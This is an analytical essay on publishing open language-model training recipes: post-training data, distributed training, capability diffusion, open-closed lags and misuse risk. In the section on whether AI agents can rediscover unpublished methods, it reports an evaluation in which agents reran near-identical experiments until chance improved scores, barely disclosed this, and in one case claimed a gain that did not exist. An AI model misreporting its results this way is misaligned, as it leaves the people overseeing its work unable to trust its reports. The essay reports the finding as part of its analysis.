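Publication has helped least with post-training. *There is no posttraining data commons* (Hall, 2026) argues that developers were extraordinarily lucky with pretraining text. Wikipedia's editors, open-source programmers and scientists had spent decades producing it for other reasons, and Common Crawl has archived about 10 petabytes of the web since 2007. Developers still had to clean the text, which was hard, but they didn't need to have it written.

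Reinforcement learning needs tasks instead of documents. A useful programming task, for example, might consist of an instruction, a computer environment with a broken program in it, and hidden tests that check whether the model has fixed it. The environment has to run reliably thousands of times. If the tests are carelessly written, the model learns to pass them without solving the problem. A web page about fixing programs has none of these parts, so somebody has to build the tasks.

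Ai2 published its reinforcement-learning tasks for Olmo 3, and Marin has released the data behind Snowball. But Feuer writes that very little high-quality material is public, and that open software for reinforcement learning is immature compared with what the leading labs use. Other new labs have made up for this by buying private datasets from brokers and hiring large engineering teams to build their own systems. Some later publish a weaker version of the software.

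The cost of computing is rising too. In *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, Lambert (2026) compares post-training to pretraining at the start of 2023, when most groups were losing access to the resources it required. He thinks a lot of funding and commitment could solve the problem. Lambert now runs Trillium Labs and is not neutral about funding for open research, but Arcee's experience is consistent with his view. When it released Trinity Large as a "preview", it still wanted to do another month of reinforcement learning.

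More publication would help here, perhaps more than for pretraining, because so little is available now. But a company that has paid for thousands of tasks has an obvious reason to keep them private. Tasks also become less useful as tests once they are public, since models may train on the answers.

### Large clusters, and training across several sites

Finding enough chips in one place can be as hard as paying for them. Before Trinity, Arcee did its post-training on 64 GPUs. Atkins said it took quite a while to secure the cluster of 2,048, and that the rest of the schedule became clear only once the company knew when the cluster would arrive.

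Some groups have tried to avoid needing one large cluster by training a model across several sites connected by the internet. Prime Intellect did this with a 10-billion-parameter model in 2024, and Nous Research developed methods to reduce the data the sites have to exchange. The main obstacle is the connection, because in ordinary training all the chips combine their corrections after every step. Marin's 535B run took a step about every 18 seconds. Sending a two-byte number for each of its parameters, about 1.07 terabytes in total, would take 2.4 hours over a connection of one gigabit per second.

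The usual solution is to let each site train its own copy of the model for hundreds of steps and then average the changes. If the sites exchanged changes every 500 steps, or about every two and a half hours at Marin's pace, even that slow connection could just about handle the traffic. Compression shrinks each transfer further. But the copies diverge between exchanges, which can make training less efficient.

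Each site also needs enough memory to hold the whole model. By Wojdyla's figures, training a 535-billion-parameter model with a standard optimizer takes almost 8 tebibytes for the parameters and related numbers alone, and one GPU has 185 gibibytes. Each site would therefore need at least 44 of these GPUs, and more in practice. A university with a good cluster might manage this, but hobbyists could not.

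Distributed training has progressed since 2024. *ImportAI 449* covers one such run, of a model with 72 billion parameters, seven times as many as Prime Intellect's early model but less than a seventh of Marin's total. Training across sites lets groups combine clusters that would be too small on their own, which could matter a great deal to a consortium of universities. The consortium would still need funding for about as many chips in total as a single-site run.

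### Whether AI agents could rediscover an unpublished method

Publishing a recipe would save the next developer very little if an AI agent could easily work out what a rival had kept secret. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI of whether agents can do this. Epoch AI chose a post-training method from a recent paper, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. It then asked two models that had never seen the paper, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, to invent a method that improved on a strong baseline. Each had 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access. Any new technique with a gain similar to SDPO's would have counted as a success.

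Neither agent came close to matching SDPO's gain. Sol achieved 35% of it on a generous count, but its method made training much slower. Its share fell to 15% when scores were compared after similar amounts of time and gains from outside the rules were left out, and even that seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5's technique brought no improvement, although the agent claimed one in its write-up. Both agents also reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score, and they barely mentioned this in their write-ups, if at all. A developer who relied on such agents would need experienced people to check their work.

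Newer models fell short of the original result, though they had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. GPT-6 Astra did best, using a partial reconstruction of SDPO. Fable 5.1 tried to implement the method but gave up after several bad results. Fable 5 did not match the paper's result even when Epoch gave it the full text. This suggests that a paper leaves out much of what makes a method work, and that also publishing the code, settings and failed attempts would save the next developer more time.

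Prime Intellect ran a separate test of AI research ability in which the agents also had no internet access. Some models chose and ran experiments much better than others, but none produced a fundamentally new method. All the winning ingredients resembled ones already in the literature.

These results suggest that a secret method can still give its owner an advantage, and that publishing it would therefore help other developers. But the evidence is limited. Epoch has tested only one method so far, and chose it because it had worked. Most human researchers given 3,000 GPU-hours would not have come up with SDPO either. A company could also run hundreds of agents, or have its staff direct them, and would need only one success.

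Agents are also improving quickly, as Owen and Bye acknowledge. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reach the same conclusion in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, based on evaluations at METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do. They add that these abilities are becoming harder to measure.

Agents have made faster progress at carrying out known methods. Import AI describes a test in which agents post-trained small base models. The best agent, using Claude Opus 4.6, scored 23.2%, compared with 7.5% for the base models and 51.1% for human teams that post-trained the same models. In September 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had scored 9.9%. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* reports that Sol did similar work inside OpenAI from a fairly vague instruction. Sol presumably had the company's own tools and data,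 which an outside developer would lack.

Agents like these could make a public record more valuable, because they can read all of it. Open Athena already offers a command-line tool for querying Marin's records. OpenRSI, a research group with partners at several American universities, has turned Marin's series of small models into a test in which agents try to improve on the human recipe. Each attempt takes 18,432 GPU-hours on Nvidia H100s, six times as many as Epoch gave each model. Any improvement an agent finds there builds on work that Marin has published.

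## How far open publication spreads capabilities

Capability diffusion is the spread of the ability to build or use models of a given capability to more people and organisations. Examples include a hospital running an open-weights model on its own servers, a start-up retraining such a model on legal contracts, and the consortium that trained Soofi S from random initial weights.

A newcomer needs much more to train a model than to run or adapt one. Running a model takes the weights and a suitable machine, or just an account with a company that hosts it. Adapting a model also takes examples or tasks and some computing, which sometimes costs only a few thousand dollars. Training one from scratch takes a corpus, a recipe, experienced people and a large cluster. Publishing a finished model therefore spreads the ability to use and adapt it, while publishing a recipe mainly spreads the ability to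 train.

Most statistics on the spread of open AI count use and adaptation, and research collectives account for little of either. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) covers about 1,500 open language models on Hugging Face, including Olmo and SmolLM. By March 2026 people had downloaded these models about 2 billion times, including 942 million downloads of Alibaba's Qwen models. In February 2026, 69% of newly uploaded fine-tuned and adapted versions were based on Qwen, 11% on Llama and about 10% on Google's Gemma. All other developers, including Mistral, DeepSeek and every research collective, shared the remaining tenth, roughly.

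These measures are crude because every request for a model's files counts as a download. Automated software tests inflate the totals, while a company that copies a model once and serves millions of people from that copy adds only one download. Qwen's lead is too large for this to matter much. The bigger limitation is that the counts don't measure how much open publication helps developers train their own models, since a developer who reads Marin's logs and then builds its own model downloads no weights.

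### Cheaper training, and who gains from it

The usual starting point for thinking about diffusion is a simple economic model from Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*. They write a model's performance as

*p* = *f*(*i*)

where *i* is the money spent on training compute and *f* is the compute efficiency, which improves over time as chips get cheaper and algorithms need fewer operations. The improvement has two effects. A given level of performance costs less, so more developers can afford it (the access effect). A given budget also buys more performance, so the developers with the most money move further ahead (the performance effect).

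The cost of training a model can fall quickly. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, an average drop of nearly fourfold a year.

As a made-up example, suppose efficiency triples every year and capability X costs $100 million to train today. A leading company spends $300 million a year on training, a smaller firm $30 million, and a research collective $6 million, about the price of Marin's latest run. The last three columns show how much the training that each budget buys would cost today.

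| Year | Cost of X | Company | Firm | Collective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 million | $300 million | $30 million | $6 million |
| 1 | $33 million | $900 million | $90 million | $18 million |
| 2 | $11 million | $2.7 billion | $270 million | $54 million |
| 3 | $3.7 million | $8.1 billion | $810 million | $162 million |

The company can train X from the start, the firm by year 2 and the collective by year 3. X has spread, but the company still gets 50 times as much from its budget as the collective does. With these fixed budgets, the collective reaches any given level later than the company by

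lag = ln(budget ratio) / ln(yearly gain in efficiency) = ln 50 / ln 3 ≈ 3.6 years

Marin measured a 3.6-fold gain in training efficiency when it switched to a mixture of experts. If a published recipe gave the collective the same gain and the company learned nothing from it, the lag would shrink by ln 3.6 / ln 3, or about 1.2 years. If the company gained just as much, everyone would need less compute to reach X, so the capability could spread even though the lag stayed the same.

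Pilz and colleagues then relax their assumptions, and most of the changes favour the leaders. Leaders increase their budgets quickly. GPT-3 cost OpenAI about $4.6 million to train in 2020, and GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million. They also keep their best methods secret. Followers do better where performance on a task has a ceiling, because the leader can hardly improve. Designing a web page from a single prompt may be such a task. According to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2至5个月* (2026), a Chinese news report on Hugging Face's autumn survey, the open-weights model GLM-5.2 beat Claude Fable 5 at this task, and its list price was $4.40 per million output tokens, compared with $50 for Claude Fable 5. On other tasks the performance effect seems stronger. A post on Interconnects describes open models as being in perpetual catch-up, because the best closed models keep making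 new and more valuable tasks possible.

The most important assumption here is that developers have only the capabilities they train themselves. This no longer holds once a company releases its weights, because the collective in the example can then have X on the same day without spending its $6 million.

### How far behind open models are

Analysts usually measure the lag between open and closed models by taking an open model's score and finding the date when a closed model first reached it. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) does this with the Progress Index, which Artificial Analysis built to compare models over time. Epoch AI uses its own Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, and averages the lag over every day from January 1 to May 28, 2026. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses METR's data on the length of tasks, measured in human working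 time, that a model can complete half the time. *How far behind are open models?* separates nine benchmarks with public questions from eight with private ones.

For models from research collectives, the best figure is the one Feuer gives for Snowball, which Marin compared with open-weights models of similar size.

| Who is behind whom | Yardstick | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro behind closed models (Raschka) | Progress Index | 64 days at release, 93 days on December 3, 2026 |
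| Amazon Ergo, the leading US open-weights model, behind closed models (Raschka) | Progress Index | 175 days at release, 177 days on December 3, 2026 |
| Leading open models behind closed ones (Hugging Face, as reported by 凤凰网) | AI World composite ranking | 2 to 5 months |
| Best open-weights model behind closed ones, early 2026 (Epoch AI) | Capabilities Index | 4 months, or 6 on a stricter test |
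| Open models behind closed ones (Mozilla) | Length of task | 4.4 months |
| Open models behind closed ones (*How far behind are open models?*) | Public benchmarks; private benchmarks | 4 to 6 months; 8 to 10 months |
| Snowball behind open-weights models of similar size (Feuer) | Marin's benchmark ranking | 9 to 15 months |

Kimi's lag grew by 29 days in the 29 days after its release because no better open model came out. Lags measured on release day therefore make open models look closer than they usually are, and Epoch AI's daily average is fairer. But Epoch AI uses a lenient test for catching up. To allow for noise, it recalculates the scores from many random resamplings of the benchmark results, and counts an open model as having caught up if it comes out ahead in at least 5% of them. The average lag rises from four months to six if the open model must have the higher best-estimate score.

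A lag of a few months can mean a substantial gap in capability. Mozilla estimates that the length of tasks closed models can complete doubles every 5.5 months. At that rate, a 4.4-month lag means that closed models can complete tasks 1.74 times as long as open models can (2^(4.4/5.5)).

Most of these figures probably understate the gap. Open models do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers tune them harder for the public ones. The leading companies also hold back some of their strongest models, so the public figures compare open models only with the models those companies sell.

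The choice of benchmarks can affect estimates of the lag more than anything else. By Raschka's measure, Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind when Meta released it in July 2024. Counting back from that release gives May 2024, when OpenAI released GPT-4o. SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip and AI industries, averaged four benchmarks from each period and set the period's best result to 100. Llama 3.1 405B scored 86. GPT-4o scored about 95, and no open model matched it until DeepSeek V3 that December. Open developers therefore took two months to catch up with GPT-4o by Raschka's measure and seven by SemiAnalysis's.

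Trends in the lag are also hard to interpret. Epoch AI puts the lag at four months, slightly more than the three-month average it earlier reported for January 2023 to October 2025. In *Prediction*, Dborin used a plot of the shrinking gap to forecast that a frontier open model would come out on December 3, 2026. Raschka measured the gap at 93 days on that date.

The upper end of Snowball's range of 9 to 15 months probably comes from a comparison with GPT-OSS, an open-weights model that OpenAI released in August 2025, almost 15 months before Snowball. Marin ranks the models on each of its benchmarks and averages the ranks, so a lower number is better. Snowball averages 8.13 and GPT-OSS averages 8.93. Marin treats a difference between two averages as statistically significant only if it is at least 4.14, so the two models are about level.

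Snowball lags partly because it was trained with relatively little compute. Its pretraining took about 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP, according to Dial, while Epoch AI puts the smaller GPT-OSS model at 5.5 × 10²³. When Marin adjusts the ranking for compute, Snowball comes first, but its lead over the runner-up is not significant. Feuer admits that the adjustment method is immature.

### Why the lags do not add up

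Snowball is 9 to 15 months behind open-weights models, which are 2 to 6 months behind closed models. Adding these figures would put Snowball 11 to 21 months behind closed models, but the sum is valid only if the models it was compared with were the best open-weights models of any size when they came out. Marin compared Snowball with models of similar size, whereas Raschka and Epoch AI look at the strongest models available.

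GPT-OSS shows how much this matters. Epoch AI gives its larger version a score of 140.8. A Qwen3 model that Alibaba had released less than two weeks earlier scored 145.8, and OpenAI's own closed o1 had already scored 142.8 in December 2024. If Snowball is level with GPT-OSS, it trails closed models by at least 22 months, more than the whole range that addition gives. (That is not a good estimate either. Marin's tests differ from Epoch AI's, and the margin of error on the GPT-OSS score is wide.)

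Nobody seems to have measured the lag for fully open models in general. Lambert's Harvard lecture allows a rough check, because he lists open-weights and fully open models separately. He lists DeepSeek R1, an open-weights reasoning model, in January 2025, and Olmo 3, the only fully open model he labels as a reasoning model, ten months later. These dates don't show whether the two models perform equally well, but the ten-month gap is consistent with Snowball's lag.

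### Four conditions for a collective to spread a capability

Open projects publish a lot and capabilities spread quickly, but that does not mean that one causes the other. For a research collective to give other developers a capability they would not otherwise have had, four things have to be true:

- other developers use what it publishes;
- the material removes an obstacle that was stopping them;
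- no other source would have supplied the same thing soon afterwards;
- the models they build with it can do things that no model they could already download can do.

There is good evidence that developers use published datasets, as the histories of the Pile and Soofi S show, but much less evidence that they use published recipes. Publishing something does not guarantee that anyone will want it. *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026), an article on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 about Hugging Face's summer survey, reports that 85.6% of the models on Hugging Face had fewer than 200 downloads in their lifetime, and that 1.5% received 99.2% of all downloads. Downloads are the wrong test for a recipe, however, because an engineer can read a training log once and use the lesson for years. Such use is even harder to trace than the reuse of datasets.

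How much a published recipe helps depends on who is using it. The leading company in the example above has its own, and a group with no access to chips cannot use one. The recipe matters most to developers in between, who can pay for a training run but have never done one. Arcee and the Soofi consortium were in roughly that position, as are many universities and national programmes. The saving for them can be large, but the final run remains expensive, so this kind of diffusion reaches dozens of organisations rather than thousands of people.

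The best objection to that is that some capabilities cost little to reproduce once the method is known. One commenter on *It Is Untenable That Near-Future AI Scenario Models …*, a post arguing that forecasts of AI's future wrongly leave out open models, points out that developers copied the first reasoning models within months, some for under $5,000. One example is DeepScaleR, a model with under 2 billion parameters that became competitive with leading models at high-school mathematics after $4,500 of further training. In such cases, lack of knowledge is the only obstacle, and a single good paper can remove it for almost anyone.

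But DeepScaleR's developers began with a small Qwen model that DeepSeek had already trained on R1's answers. Qwen's developer and DeepSeek had paid for the expensive steps and given away the weights. The example shows that capabilities can spread very cheaply through adaptation, but it provides little evidence about training from scratch.

Some obstacles may remain no matter what is published. In Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), Lambert suggests that closed labs could pull ahead by running reinforcement learning directly on feedback from their users. A collective without millions of users could not do this even if the method were fully published. Lambert thinks the long-term gap is more about economics than ability.

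### The other channels

The hardest condition to meet is that no other source would have supplied the material, because companies give away so much themselves. According to 华尔街见闻, most of the open models with more than 100 billion parameters that American developers released in the first seven months of 2026 were adaptations of Chinese ones. Some of these only compressed a model or converted it for different hardware, so the count overstates the amount of new work. But there were few original models, mainly Nvidia's Nemotron 3 models, Arcee's Trinity Large and Inkling, from the start-up Thinking Machines Lab. An American developer who wants a very large model usually starts from a company's weights rather than a collective's recipe.

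Companies rarely release their training data. Mozilla found that none of the 16 notable open releases it examined came with the information about training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. This is the strongest argument that collectives spread capabilities, because anyone who wants a documented corpus of trillions of tokens, with the proportions worked out, has to get it from a few publishers such as Ai2 and Hugging Face. Nvidia is the important exception, and it supplied about four fifths of the data for the first training phase of Soofi S. Without the collectives, the Soofi S team would have had a poorer corpus and perhaps a later start, but it could probably still have trained a model.

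Distillation, which even Ai2 used for Olmo 3, spreads a model's capabilities without revealing how its developer made it. A developer trains on the stronger model's answers and does not need its weights, so the method also works with closed models, although companies usually forbid this in their terms of use. It is unclear how much of the short lag between open-weights and closed models comes from distillation, because a developer who broke a rival's terms has no reason to say so.

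People also carry methods with them when they change jobs. Pilz and colleagues wrote in 2023 that leading developers had become so secretive that their advances now spread mainly in this way, apart from leaks and independent rediscovery. They also discuss theft of the weights by a rival or a state. Staff can take knowledge out of a collective as well as into one, as some of Ai2's top researchers did when they went to Microsoft. An experienced engineer brings the kind of judgement that Marin's logs only partly record. Nobody has good figures on how much capability spreads through job changes.

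A failed forecast gives some idea of the combined strength of these channels. In his essay *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that open models would fall much further behind, arguing that nearly all algorithmic progress now happened inside leading labs that had stopped publishing. The post on AI scenarios quotes this prediction and contrasts it with a then-current Epoch AI estimate that open models were about a year behind. Epoch AI's later estimates are three and four months. Its method may have changed, so the lag may not have shrunk by that much, but open-weights models have clearly not fallen much further behind.

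The leading labs did not resume publishing their methods, so the followers must have got what they needed in other ways. Research collectives are an unlikely source, because their own models trail the open-weights ones by nine months or more. Moonshot or DeepSeek can hardly have learned from Marin how to train a model better than Marin's. The followers may have used the collectives' datasets, but they much more plausibly got the rest from their own research, each other's papers, distillation and new staff.

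### What the collectives take from companies

Ideas flow from companies to collectives at least as much as in the other direction. Dial lists eight standard components in the design of Marin's 535-billion-parameter model and about a dozen less common ones. Many of the standard ones come from company research:

- Google researchers introduced grouped-query attention, which saves memory by letting several queries share the same keys.
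- DeepSeek popularised shared experts, the blocks in a mixture of experts that process every token.
- Nvidia published the LatentMoE compression method.
- Alibaba's Qwen team developed the form of gated attention that lets a model turn down the output of an attention layer.

Marin deliberately stayed close to the published literature. Dial explains that the team wanted a base for later reinforcement learning, and that a familiar design would let it apply what others had learned. The team also followed published work with Marin's 32B model, which it rescued by switching to the architecture of Qwen3 32B.

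It is difficult to divide the credit between Marin and the earlier work it builds on. A developer who copies Marin's recipe is mostly copying ideas that companies had already published. Marin adds evidence that the parts work together at a given size, along with the exact settings, the code and a list of what went wrong. These additions can save a newcomer months on something it could have done anyway, but the effect lasts only until another developer publishes an equally good recipe. If that would have taken six months, Marin's publication brought the capability forward by six months.

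### What people can already download

The last condition, that the resulting models do something new, is not currently met for general ability. Snowball performs about as well as a model that anyone could have downloaded in August 2025. Marin's 535-billion-parameter model will be much stronger, but its pretraining used only about a quarter of the compute that Epoch AI estimates for DeepSeek V4 Pro, whose weights have been public since April 2026. A more efficient recipe could make up for some of the difference, but Dial describes Marin's goal as approaching the frontier rather than building the model users would choose first.

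There are exceptions for special purposes. Soofi S is better at German than the Nvidia model it was patterned on, and a developer with its own corpus can also decide what a model should not learn. Training from scratch can also free a developer from licence terms. Lambert notes that a company selling access to Kimi K3 needs a separate agreement once its revenue passes $20 million. Any of these advantages might matter a great deal to a university, but none is a new general capability. Whether the spread of recipes is dangerous is a separate question from how far they spread.

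This spread depends on companies continuing to release their models' weights, which they do for commercial reasons that can change. Meta, whose Llama models once led the field, launched Muse Spark in April 2026 without the weights and only later released an open version. Alibaba did not release the weights of Qwen3-Max. Mozilla reports that policymakers in Washington debated banning open weights in the summer of 2026 but decided against it.

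If every company stopped releasing weights tomorrow, the weights that people had already downloaded would still work, but they would become steadily more outdated. Judging by Snowball's lag, the collectives would need roughly a year to catch up with the last company releases, at least among smaller models. It could well take longer, because companies that stop releasing weights may also stop publishing the papers from which Marin took much of its design. Once the collectives caught up, their recipes would be the main public way to build anything better.

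## Whether publishing recipes adds to the risk of misuse

A model built from Marin's or Ai2's recipe would, for now, be weaker than models that anyone can already download. How reassuring that is depends on what a release is compared with. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) use the term marginal risk for the added risk of deliberate misuse from open models, beyond that from closed models or older technology such as web search.

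As a made-up example, suppose a criminal group has a 1% chance of carrying out some attack without AI, 3% with the best model it can download, and 3.1% if it can also use a published recipe. The recipe accounts for only 0.1 of the 2.1 percentage points that AI has added.

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes how analysts can estimate such numbers. They first work out the risk without language models, using past cases, statistics and expert review, and then estimate how much the models add. That baseline is suitable for judging how dangerous AI is overall, but someone deciding whether to publish one more recipe should use a baseline that includes everything already public.

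Updating the baseline with every release can hide the total increase in risk. If ten projects each add 0.1 percentage points, none looks reckless, but together they raise the group's chance of success from 3% to 4%.

Kapoor and colleagues ask analysts to complete six steps, which *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) summarises:

1. specify the threat;
2. analyse the risk that exists without open models;
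3. analyse the existing defences;
4. give evidence of the marginal risk;
5. analyse how hard it would be to defend against that added risk;
6. state the uncertainties and assumptions.

In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) reviewed research on seven kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks, bioweapons and scams. They found that most studies did not clearly assess the marginal risk, meaning the risk that open models add beyond existing technology. Some of them have a stake in openness, including two EleutherAI researchers and Percy Liang, a founder of Marin. But Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), who work on the dangers, also call it unclear how much risk open weights add, even though their *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* lists many ways in which open weights are harder to control than closed models.

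### Weights, data, code and failure reports

Kapoor and colleagues count a model as open if its weights are widely available, whether or not the data and code are. Governments tend to do the same. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026), in *Unbundling AI Openness*, point out that the most thorough policy document on the subject, a 2024 report by a US Commerce Department agency, deals almost entirely with the risks of publishing weights. They want policymakers to judge each component separately.

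The focus on weights is understandable, because someone who downloads a model can misuse it the same day. Nobel and colleagues give the example of WormGPT, a tool that criminals used to write malware and phishing emails. Its makers built it on GPT-J, whose weights EleutherAI had released in 2021, and did not need EleutherAI's training logs.

The other components save time and money for people who train models. *Publication decisions for large language models*, a study of nine models similar to GPT-3, estimates these savings. Its figures are best guesses, with 90% confidence intervals in brackets.

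| Component | Use to someone with bad aims | Estimated saving for developers |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Can run the model at once and remove its refusals | Half a month of progress on applications (0 to 2 months), little towards stronger models |
| Data | Can train on it, or search it for harmful material | Four weeks for EleutherAI's GPT-NeoX-20B (1 to 10 weeks) |
| Code | Can train a model, given a cluster | Two months for GPT-NeoX-20B (1 to 6 months), two weeks for Meta's OPT-175B (1 to 6 weeks) |
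| Settings | Can skip some trial runs | 8% of the compute for a copy of GPT-3 (1% to 20%) |
| Failure reports | Can diagnose faults in a run | No estimate |

Published code would have helped EleutherAI's part-time volunteers far more than Meta's engineers. Failure reports probably carry the least risk of misuse, because they are useful mainly to people who already have a large run under way. For example, a report that a training run broke down without QK-Norm does not help someone write phishing emails.

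Data can do harm even if nobody trains a model on it, as the links to abuse images in LAION-5B showed. It can also contribute to harm through the models trained on it. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weights image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. Stability AI trained one of the best-known open image generators, Stable Diffusion, partly on LAION's data. The company could probably have assembled a similar dataset itself, so the marginal risk of publishing LAION's depends on how much time that would have taken.

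A published recipe shares some of the properties that make published weights risky. Its publisher cannot withdraw it and knows even less about who is using it. A recipe also gives developers more freedom than weights do, because it lets them change what the model learns from the start of training, but far fewer people can use it.

A recipe is also harder to test than a set of weights. Before publishing weights, a developer can check whether the model helps with an attack, and can retrain it the way a criminal might. The effect of a recipe depends on what other people change and how much compute they have, so the fourth step of the framework, evidence of marginal risk, becomes a forecast about models that do not exist yet.

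### The case that recipes add little

Someone who wants to do harm would normally choose the strongest model available and adapt it. Casper and colleagues note that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weights text models to disable their safeguards. Training a weaker model from scratch would be slower and more expensive.

This argument holds only while companies keep publishing the weights of capable models that contain the dangerous knowledge. A company can filter its training data so that its model learns little about pathogens, for example. Casper and colleagues report that filtering seems to give more durable protection when it covers a whole scientific field than when it targets behaviors such as refusing harmful requests. If companies filtered well, publishing a recipe along with an unfiltered corpus would add more to the risk than it does now. Even then, it would probably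 be cheaper to train an existing model further on the missing material than to train a new one from scratch.

The cost of computing is a second barrier. The final run for Marin's 535-billion-parameter model would have cost about $6 million at commercial rates, and repeating it would cost nearly as much. But training costs fall over time. *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024) puts the cost of training a model of GPT-2's class at around $20. If efficiency tripled every year, Marin's run would cost about $220,000 after three years. The lower cost would matter mainly if companies had stopped releasing weights, since otherwise better models would be free to download by then.

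A new method could lower the barrier much faster. One commenter on *It Is Untenable That Near-Future AI Scenario Models …* compares large computing clusters to uranium enrichment plants, which governments can control because they are hard to hide. The commenter worries that "one good paper" could show how to turn a 200-billion-parameter model into a weak form of general intelligence. Monitoring large clusters could not prevent that. The worry is reasonable, but it concerns a breakthrough, and most of what Marin publishes carefully combines methods that were already published.

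It is also unclear how many people would misuse a recipe. Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the scenario *AI 2027*, replied to the same post that his view of the danger from open weights depends on how many groups want to build a "super virus" and lack only the knowledge a language model could supply. He would be much more concerned if someone showed him ten such groups. The number that could misuse a recipe must be smaller still, because a group would have to be able to train a large language model but lack expertise in biology.

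States are the most likely exception. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint project of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.ai, notes that even running and fine-tuning the largest open-weights models takes substantial compute and expertise. It concludes that the risk of misuse of such models comes mainly from well-resourced actors. Some of these actors could also afford a training run, but they could hire people who already know how to do one.

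### The case that recipes matter

A developer who trains a model from scratch can leave out safeguards. This is currently a small advantage, because safeguards are easy to remove from downloaded weights. The advantage would grow if researchers found safeguards that survive fine-tuning, but Casper and colleagues doubt that any could withstand enough fine-tuning. They think the realistic aim is to make removal a lot of work.

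Independence from suppliers is a bigger advantage of having a recipe. A government or armed group that relies on downloaded weights can keep the copies it has, but it gets a better model only if a company chooses to publish one. With a recipe, chips and staff, it can keep improving its own models. Many universities and national programmes want recipes for the same reason, and a publisher cannot give this independence only to them.

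Publication is also permanent. In April 2025, OpenAI found that an update had made GPT-4o too flattering and returned to an earlier version. As Casper and colleagues point out, OpenAI could not have done that with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weights model that anyone can copy. A recipe is at least as hard to withdraw, since an engineer who has read it will remember the main idea even after deleting the file.

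Small improvements also add up, so looking at one release at a time is most misleading for them. The optimizer Muon spread from a hobbyists' speed contest to Moonshot's Kimi, and Arcee then chose to use it because of Kimi's success. None of those publications would have looked dangerous when it appeared. This is difficult to use as an argument for secrecy because nobody can tell in advance which of a hundred small tricks will matter, so a rule strict enough to include Muon would have to cover nearly all research on training.

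The companies with the most compute can also read everything the collectives publish. Any new method that works at scale is worth more to them in absolute terms than to a small lab, so publishing it could speed up the most advanced systems. *Publication decisions for large language models* estimates with 90% confidence that training code published long after the model it copies speeds up leading companies by no more than a month, because they already have their own code. A major efficiency gain that was new to them would be an exception.

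Lambert is less worried. In Interconnects' *Transparency and (shifting) priority stacks*, written while he was at Ai2, he says that most of the downsides of transparency he has seen concern competition between companies, provided the leading labs keep their weights private. That seems right about the recipes published so far. He accepts that some new algorithmic tricks may need to be shared with only a few approved outsiders, again mostly for commercial reasons.

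### How Leahy and EleutherAI changed course

Connor Leahy has taken both sides of this argument. In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, but withheld the full version, fearing people would use it to produce spam and false news. Leahy, then an undergraduate in Munich, set out to copy it. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, he describes spending about 200 hours and €600 to €800, plus free computing from Google. He had to guess some details that OpenAI left out of its paper, such as how the learning rate changed during training. He planned to release the weights on July 1 unless someone gave him a convincing reason not to.

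After talking to OpenAI staff and a safety researcher, he decided against it, mainly because of the precedent. He thought researchers should get used to respecting each other's safety concerns before one of them built something truly dangerous.

The copy was also much weaker than he had believed. In *Addendum*, Leahy compares the two models' scores on several tests. The scores are perplexities, and

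perplexity = e^loss

so lower is better. On LAMBADA, which asks a model to guess the last word of a passage, GPT-2 scored 8.63 and Leahy's model 109.47. GPT-2 therefore gave the right word a probability of about 12% on (geometric) average, and the copy gave it less than 1%. Leahy still kept the weights back, partly because someone might save compute by starting from them. But his code and his instructions for rebuilding the dataset were already public. He had withheld the model and published the recipe.

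His restraint had little practical effect. The same year, two master's students with no experience of language modelling released their own replication. They argued in *OpenGPT-2* that an overwhelming number of people could do the same.

In 2020, Leahy co-founded EleutherAI to replicate GPT-3. He told VentureBeat, in *Meet the people trying to replicate and open source OpenAI's GPT-3*, that such models would become cheap whether or not his group released one, and that the group's main influence would be to give academics access. Stella Biderman of EleutherAI later made a similar point in a statement to the US Senate, writing that the founders felt OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-3 had held back research on its limitations and biases.

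EleutherAI's *Why Release a Large Language Model* defends release by arguing that safety researchers need to look inside large models, and that another model the size of GPT-3 would not cause a disaster because GPT-3 had not. It also argues that secrecy would not keep the technology from well-funded groups, several of which were already building similar models. In EleutherAI's view, more than 99% of the damage from GPT-3 came when OpenAI published the GPT-3 paper, because it showed how simple such a model was to build.

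The claim that most of the harm comes from revealing that something works is a good defence of releasing a copy, but it counts against publishing a new method. If so, the first recipe is the dangerous publication, and the weights of a later replica hardly matter. EleutherAI wrote that it would not release a model of truly unprecedented size, such as one with a quadrillion parameters, because nobody could know what such a system might do.

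By 2022, Leahy was running Conjecture, an AI safety company. Its *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022) covers information hazards, meaning knowledge that can do harm by spreading. Conjecture was concerned with knowledge that would bring forward artificial general intelligence. Staff had to label each project secret, private or public, and share secret ones only with people on a written list. Nearly all the policy's examples are parts of a recipe, such as code or techniques that train networks faster. Even revealing that Conjecture was using a published technique for faster training counted as a hazard, because it would draw attention to the technique.

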